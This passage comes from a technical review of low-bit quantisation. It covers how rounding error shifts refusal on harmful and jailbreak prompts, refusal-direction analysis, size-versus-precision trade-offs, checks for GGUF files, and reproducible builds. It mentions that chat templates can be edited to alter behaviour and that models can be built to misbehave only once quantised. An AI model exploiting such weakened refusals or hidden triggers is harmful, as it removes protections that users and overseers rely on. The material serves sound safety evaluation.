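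A general loss of ability does not explain the changes either. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability to predict ordinary text, yet its refusals changed the most. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, damaged text prediction the most in every model, but it did not change how often Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies.

### Reversing, shuffling and rescaling the error

To separate the size of the error from its pattern, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the 4-bit ones, which gives the rounding error E of every weight. Adding different versions of E to the original weights W produced 16-bit models with controlled errors:

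- The reversed model, W − E, moves every weight by the same amount as rounding does but in the opposite direction.
- Three shuffled models contain the same errors, assigned to different weights within each group of 64.
- Three random models contain normally distributed noise, scaled to match the size of the error in each row.
- Two rescaled models, W + ½E and W + 2E, keep the pattern and change the size.

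Kaya tested these models in the two cases where the 4-bit copy had shown an effect. The figures are again percentage-point changes in compliance.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, replies already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three models) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random (three models) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
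| Average of the six shuffled and random models | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effect on refusal depends on more than the size of the error, because reversing the error keeps its size but gives an estimate with the opposite sign in both models. Neither reversed result is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the result for the real error. The shuffled and random errors have an average effect close to zero, so neither model has a strong general tendency to refuse more or less when disturbed.

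The size of the error still has some influence. Averaging the real and reversed results for Llama-3.2-3B gives a change of −3.3 points that does not depend on the error's sign, about a third of the total. The three shuffled models also averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real effect. A weaker form of the first explanation could therefore be true alongside the second.

Kaya describes both changes as specific to the rounding error, but other kinds of error also changed compliance. One random error raised Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 6.5 points and one shuffled error lowered it by 7.3, both significant changes. The six control results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real 4-bit copy is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. With so few controls, the rounding error's effect could come from the same distribution as theirs. If so, the size of the error would limit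 how far refusal is likely to move, and the error's pattern would determine the direction.

A quality check can miss such a change. In the half-size version of Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts rose by only about 0.5%, but compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

Other quantisation methods produce different errors, and their effects on compliance varied. AWQ raised compliance by 4.8 points in Qwen2.5-3B and did not significantly change it in Llama-3.2-3B. GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points in Llama-3.2-3B, but the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B was too damaged to test. MXFP4 lowered it by 16 points in Llama-3.2-3B, although its errors had almost nothing in common with those of the default format. Comparing two files' errors is therefore not a reliable way to predict whether they will behave alike.

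llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, made without an importance matrix, did not significantly shift either model. The changes were −1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, both opposite in sign to those of the default MLX format. The judge's verdict still changed for 15.8% and 11.5% of the prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled. The slightly larger size of Q4_K_M does not explain the difference for Qwen2.5-3B, because an MLX copy that also used 5 bits per weight raised its compliance by 4.1 points.

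A study of more models gives some support to the first explanation. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) estimates that 4-bit quantisation lowered the refusal rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points across eight small models. Kaya's results are compatible with a small general drop, since individual models can differ from the average by much more than 3.6 points.

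### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model's activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging these points over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on this one direction. The further a prompt's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse.

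Quantisation barely changes this direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97, or an angle of less than about 14 degrees, between the original's direction and that of every AWQ and GPTQ copy tested. Some of those copies had lost most of their refusals, but the similarity was no lower in copies that had lost refusals than in the others. Kadadekar did not measure this in GGUF files.

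A model can stop refusing even if its refusal direction stays the same, as an example with two numbers instead of thousands shows. Suppose harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (0, 1), and the later layers produce a refusal when the first number is above 2. The refusal direction is the difference, (4, 0). If quantisation lowers the first number by 1.5 for every prompt, the averages become (2.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1). Their difference is still (4, 0), so the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 1. But a harmful prompt at (3, 1) moves to (1.5, 1), so the model complies. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two directions, so it doesn't detect changes in where individual prompts lie or in how the later layers respond.

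A prompt's position along the refusal direction is only a weak guide to whether a quantised copy will refuse it. Kaya found that harmful requests moved back along this direction by an average of 0.80 units in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, consistent with its increased compliance. Reversing the quantisation error moved them slightly forward. However, one random error moved them back by 0.66 and MXFP4 moved them back by 0.61, and neither made the model more compliant. The ordinary 4-bit copy moved jailbreak prompts back further, by 1.42, without a significant change in behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error changed refusal the most but moved the prompts in the opposite direction to the one that change would suggest.

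Kadadekar also looked at individual neurons, labelling one "safety-associated" if the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts was in the top 5% for its layer. Quantisation caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others, a difference far too large to be chance. The ratio was about the same in copies that kept their refusals, so it does not by itself explain why refusal suffers. Neurons chosen for a large difference may also have larger activations in general, which could make their errors larger for reasons unrelated to safety.

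### Recognising danger without refusing

A model could also fail to refuse because it no longer recognises that a request is dangerous. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Alarm*, using six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's internal state could lead it to produce later. They applied it just before each reply began and counted the words related to safety, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and to compliance, such as "sure" and "method".

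Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt produces more safety words than a harmless prompt that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 is chance level. For three ordinary Qwen3 models, the table gives this score, the same score for compliance words, and the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful reply. Each cell shows the 16-bit result, then the 4-bit one.

| Model | Safety words | Compliance words | Harmful replies |
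|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |

Quantisation barely reduced recognition of danger, except in the smallest of the three models. Compliance words became relatively more common on harmful prompts in all three, and Prosvirnin and colleagues call this growth of compliance the main vulnerability of quantised models. Their own behavioural tests don't support this, because none of the models gave more harmful replies and all three refused slightly more often. Compliance words are also ambiguous because, as the researchers note, a polite refusal that offers an alternative uses many of them.

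One of the other models was a version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed. Its safety-word score rose from 0.593 to 0.679 at 4 bits because the number of safety words fell even more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, where it dropped from 18.5 to 15.2 per prompt. The researchers suggest that rounding partly erased the edit, but the share of harmful replies fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, about nine prompts out of 313, and the measured refusal rate stayed at zero.

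### From 4 bits to 3

Removing one bit roughly doubles the typical rounding error, as the error-variance formula for Q3_K implies. If σ in the margin example also doubles, from 0.7 to 1.4, the chance of a flip changes as follows:

| Margin | Chance of a flip with σ = 0.7 | Chance of a flip with σ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 3.2 | Less than 0.001% | 1.1% |

The increase is largest, in percentage points, for decisions of medium difficulty, which were almost safe at 4 bits. How suddenly a model loses its refusals therefore depends on how its margins are spread. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* argues that if a single layer determines refusal, many prompts will have similar margins, so many refusals can fail within a narrow range of error. If several layers contribute independently, the margins are more spread out and refusals decline more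 gradually.

Kaya's doubled 4-bit errors are about as large as 3-bit errors. They raised compliance by 10.7 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 17.8 points in Llama-3.2-3B, somewhat less than twice the 4-bit effects. These figures can't reliably predict the effect of 3-bit files, because doubling keeps the 4-bit error pattern, whereas rounding to 3 bits creates a new one.

In the Q3_K example, the errors in the eight weights are about 1.8 times as large overall at 3 bits as at 4 bits, but the two sets of errors are practically unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.02. Three of the weights have errors with opposite signs at 3 and 4 bits. If the weights were spread evenly between the available values and the 3-bit step were exactly twice the 4-bit step, the expected similarity would be −0.25. A 3-bit copy could therefore change refusal in the opposite direction to a 4-bit copy of the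 same model.

A real Q3_K_M file also differs from the doubled-error models in that it stores some tensors at higher precision, so the error does not double everywhere. An importance matrix changes which way some weights round, so the results of a refusal test on one publisher's Q3_K_M file may not hold for another's.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Different methods mostly damaged the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between methods in the size of the error on each text. Kaya's results suggest that the direction of a change in refusal is much less consistent between methods.

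Repeating Kaya's experiment at 3 bits would be harder because the model's general abilities may also suffer. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) used similar controls to study a preference for pandas that a model had picked up in training. The original model was already worse at the task at 3 bits, so only the 8-bit and 4-bit results measured the preference cleanly. A test of refusal at 3 bits would likewise need to distinguish a model that has become more willing to help with harmful requests from one that has become worse at following any request.

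## Choosing, making and checking a 3-bit file

A user with a fixed amount of memory often has to choose between a larger model at 3 bits and a smaller one at higher precision. A 4-bit copy of the larger model is usually the safer choice if it fits, but the decision is harder when only the 3-bit copy does.

### The memory for a 14B and an 8B model

A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 6.8 GB in Q3_K_M (3.9 bits per weight). That is nearly the same size as Kurt's Q6_K file of Llama-3.1-8B, which is 6,283 MiB (6.6 GB). The gap can be wider because names like "14B" are rounded. Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion weights and would need about 7.2 GB in Q3_K_M, while Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion and would need 6.7 GB in Q6_K.

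The key-value cache adds slightly more for the larger model. According to *Tetra* (2026), a 16-bit cache for 8,192 tokens takes 1.34 GB for Qwen3-14B and 1.21 GB for Qwen3-8B. With the cache included, the totals are 8.5 and 7.9 GB. At 30,000 tokens, the totals would be about 12.1 and 11.1 GB, so a 12 GB graphics card could hold only the 8B model unless the user also quantised the cache.

The two models should generate text at similar speeds if memory bandwidth is the limit, but reading a prompt takes about 80% more arithmetic with the 14B model. *Bench360* (2025), a benchmark of locally run models, reports that quantisation lets a larger model fit in 24 GB but does not reduce the number of operations per token. Among the models that fit, some smaller 16-bit ones used less energy than larger quantised ones.

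### More weights or more bits

In an early study, *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. For a fixed total number of bits, accuracy rose as they used larger models with fewer bits per weight, from 16 down to 4. The trend reversed at 3 bits, where the largest OPT and Pythia models scored close to chance. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the rounding used no calibration data. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer thought that calibrated methods could make fewer than 4 bits worthwhile.

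Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, that the best precision depends on the task. They compared Qwen3 models in about 1,700 settings, counting the memory used by both the weights and the cache. On AIME 2025, the 8B model at 8 bits consistently did better than the 14B model at 4 bits, although their weights took up nearly the same space. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge, 4 bits was generally the best use of memory. They suggest that mathematics needs precise weights, while knowledge benefits from more of them. They used GPTQ and did not test 3 bits.

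Sukthanker and Cameron did not test Qwen3-14B in Q3_K_M either, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The table compares the benefit of the larger model at 16 bits with the loss they measured after quantising Qwen3-8B from 16 bits to Q3_K_M.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, 16-bit | Qwen3-14B, 16-bit | Gain from the larger model | Loss from Q3_K_M in the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.0 | 77.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
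| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| AIME | 71.2 | 73.6 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

Q6_K usually loses very little, so the 14B model at 3 bits should score about 2 points higher on MMLU than the 8B model at 6 bits, but the 8B model could be ahead on AIME. The estimate may understate the 14B model's scores, because larger models usually lose less quality to quantisation. In the tests by Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B in Q3_K still scored about 3 points higher on GSM8K than the 7B model in Q5_K. The 14B model is therefore the better first choice for general knowledge, and the 8B model for long mathematical problems.

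With fewer bits, the larger model can lose its advantage altogether. Sukthanker and Cameron tested these published GGUF files:

| File | Size | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Q4_K_M | 2.50 GB | 68.3 | 84.8 | 96.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Q3_K_M | 4.12 GB | 71.0 | 86.5 | 95.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, IQ2_XXS | 4.47 GB | 65.2 | 71.2 | 85.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, Q2_K | 5.75 GB | 73.8 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 63.0 |

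The IQ2_XXS file of the 14B model uses about 2.4 bits per weight. It is larger than the 3-bit file of the 8B model but did much worse on every test. The Q2_K file, at about 3.1 bits per weight, recovered most of the loss. The 8B and 14B files did no better than the 4B model in competition mathematics, although they take up far more memory.

*Tetra* reports results for two quantised models that are closer in size. Qwen3-8B in IQ2_S, a 2.86 GB file, scored 65.5% on MMLU and 85.6% on GSM8K. A 4-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B, with 2.67 GB of weights, scored 68.1% and 89.0%. With these ordinary post-training methods, a larger model seems to stop being worthwhile somewhere between 3 and 2 bits, and at a higher bit width for difficult mathematics.

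Training a model for low precision changes the best trade-off between model size and bits per weight. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates that, with 8 GB for the weights, such models make the best use of memory at 2 bits with evenly spaced values, or at 1 bit with values fitted to the weights. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best precision falls as the training budget grows. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a large model with experts stored at about 2 bits and further training to recover accuracy. It argues for taking the largest model possible and quantising it to fewer bits. Someone who only rounds a finished model cannot expect the same result.

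A larger model can also be worthwhile if a program can check its answers. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) gave models up to 50 attempts at each programming task. Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits largely preserved the set of tasks that a model solved at least once, whereas choosing a smaller model could shrink that set. But extra attempts may not make up for severe damage from quantisation. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters answered each multiple-choice question twice at 3 bits, with the options in a different order each time. They scored 25.5 and 41.3 points lower, respectively, than the same models answering once at 6 bits, which used about the same computing resources.

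### An order of checks

The quickest checks should come first, because they can explain a failure in the later ones. One is the effective number of bits per weight. Sukthanker and Cameron found that Unsloth's "2-bit" files of Qwen3-1.7B use between 2.82 and 3.62 bits per weight, so labels are a poor basis for comparison. Another is the file's list of tensor types, which shows whether any matrices fell back to a larger format.

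Next, the user should compare the file's chat template with the one the model's developer published. A missing template can make a good file look broken, as it did for TheBloke's builds of DeepSeek-Coder. Someone can also edit the template to deliberately change the model's behaviour without touching the weights.

A file's metadata may show whether the publisher used an importance matrix, because `llama-quantize` records this in entries whose names begin with `quantize.imatrix`. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) found such entries in 62 of 198 popular GGUF builds. A file without them may still have been calibrated, because a publisher can hide them. Some small models failed even with calibration, so finding the entries does not guarantee that the file works.

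KL divergence comes next because it requires a reference model. If the 16-bit original is too large to run, an 8-bit copy is usually close enough for judging a 3-bit file. A divergence far above that of other 3-bit builds of the same model is a good reason to reject the file. Perplexity can also reveal the worst failures. In all five non-functional builds that Patodiya measured, it was at least 27 times that of the original model.

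A short task screen then tests whether the file can do useful work. Patodiya used 15 easy programming problems that all 23 healthy builds had solved in an earlier test. The screen took a median of 30 seconds per file on a home graphics card. If the 15 problems had been drawn at random from the full set, at least one healthy build would have failed 94% of the time. For other uses, a user can choose simple tasks that the original model always completes, and run them with the same software and template as in normal use. Checking only for repetitive or endless text is not enough, because three of the seven broken builds showed neither.

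The last check is for changes in refusal, which the other checks don't measure. The original, an 8-bit copy and the 3-bit copy should all be given the same prompts, including harmless ones that sound suspicious. The 8-bit copy is a control, as in Kaya's tests, because even very slight rounding changes whether a model refuses some prompts. A clear net change in refusals in the 3-bit copy alone would be much better evidence of an effect than changes on individual prompts.

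The test should let replies finish, because Kaya's judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9% of the replies cut off at the token limit, compared with 12.9% of the others.

The number of prompts depends on how small a change the test has to rule out. Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the formula

n ≈ 6.18 × p ÷ m²

where p is the share of items on which the two models' results differ and m is the largest acceptable change in the overall rate. The formula gives an 80% chance of showing that the change is smaller than m if the true change is zero. In Kaya's first test, up to 18.5% of the verdicts changed at 4 bits. At 18%, ruling out a change of 5 points takes about 450 prompts, and ruling out a change of 2 points takes about 2,800. A 3-bit copy may need more, because more of its verdicts are likely to change.

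If no published file passes, the user can make one from the 16-bit weights with an importance matrix, then repeat the checks. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows. If reliable refusals matter more than knowledge, this may mean choosing a smaller model.

### What a file's origin can prove

A digital signature can show who published a file, but not which weights and settings they used. Checking those requires rebuilding the file from the original weights and comparing the two. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. None had all the information needed for a reliable rebuild. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but only 19 named the version of llama.cpp, and none fully described how the publisher had compiled it.

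The compiler settings can affect the file because some processors can multiply and add in one operation, rounding once instead of twice. This difference can change which scale factor the encoder chooses. In a Q4_K_M file of a 1.5B model, it changed 0.22% of the weights, though the effect on perplexity was too small to distinguish from zero. A mismatch therefore does not prove that someone tampered with the file.

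Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the four Q4_K_M files from the information on the model pages alone. After they added the compiler setting and copied each tensor's format from the published file, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an Intel-compatible processor.

They could not reproduce the importance matrix, even from the same sample text. Their values typically differed from the publisher's by only 0.0055%, but using them changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a build should therefore provide the matrix itself, along with the 16-bit GGUF file, the tensor formats and the llama.cpp version. Compiling llama.cpp with `-ffp-contract=off` made the results identical on the two types of processor and in all four formats that Liu and Tsai tested.

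An exact match proves that the conversion is faithful, but a faithful conversion may still fail. Patodiya exactly reproduced five Ollama files that were broken. Finding the same weights in several places is not independent confirmation either, since the broken Phi-3.5-mini file had the same tensors as three Hugging Face uploads under other names. A rebuild also cannot rule out deliberate harm, because a model can be built to behave well at full precision and badly once quantised, as Egashira and colleagues showed in 2025.

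### Using and documenting quantised models

Researchers sometimes use a quantised copy because the original does not fit on their hardware. If the copy fails, they may mistake a problem with one build for a limit of the model or of the precision. Patodiya cites SynConfRoute, a study that measured a score of 0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in Q2_K and attributed it to the low precision. Patodiya's calibrated builds at the same level worked, though the file SynConfRoute used is not known for certain.

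Comparisons between quantisation methods can be just as fragile. Amogh Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, using five samples from the same calibration text. Changing the sample changed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Researchers who use a quantised copy to draw conclusions about the original model should repeat part of the experiment on the original and compare individual answers. They should also identify the exact file, preferably by its hash, and give the software version and chat template. If they are studying what people run at home, the quantised file is the right one to test, but the result still applies only to that build.

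Developers who have tested only the original model should say so in the model card, and should not present its scores or refusal rates as results for quantised copies. They can also publish and test their own quantised builds. Qwen released its 3B coding model in only Q2_K and Q3_K_M, two of the four low-bit formats that Ollama offers, and both builds worked.

Two similar average scores are not enough to show that a quantised copy is "equivalent" to the original. Singh examined 16 claims of equivalence in papers, model cards and software documentation. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none came with the individual answers behind it. Singh recommends that developers set that limit in advance, release the individual answers, run a paired test against the limit, report how many answers changed, and compare the number of questions they used with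 the number the test needs.

GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, can be too small for that last comparison. At the typical rate of changed answers in Singh's data, showing that two models score within 2 points of each other on it takes 1,184 problems. For the quarter of comparisons with the most changed answers, it takes at least 3,068.
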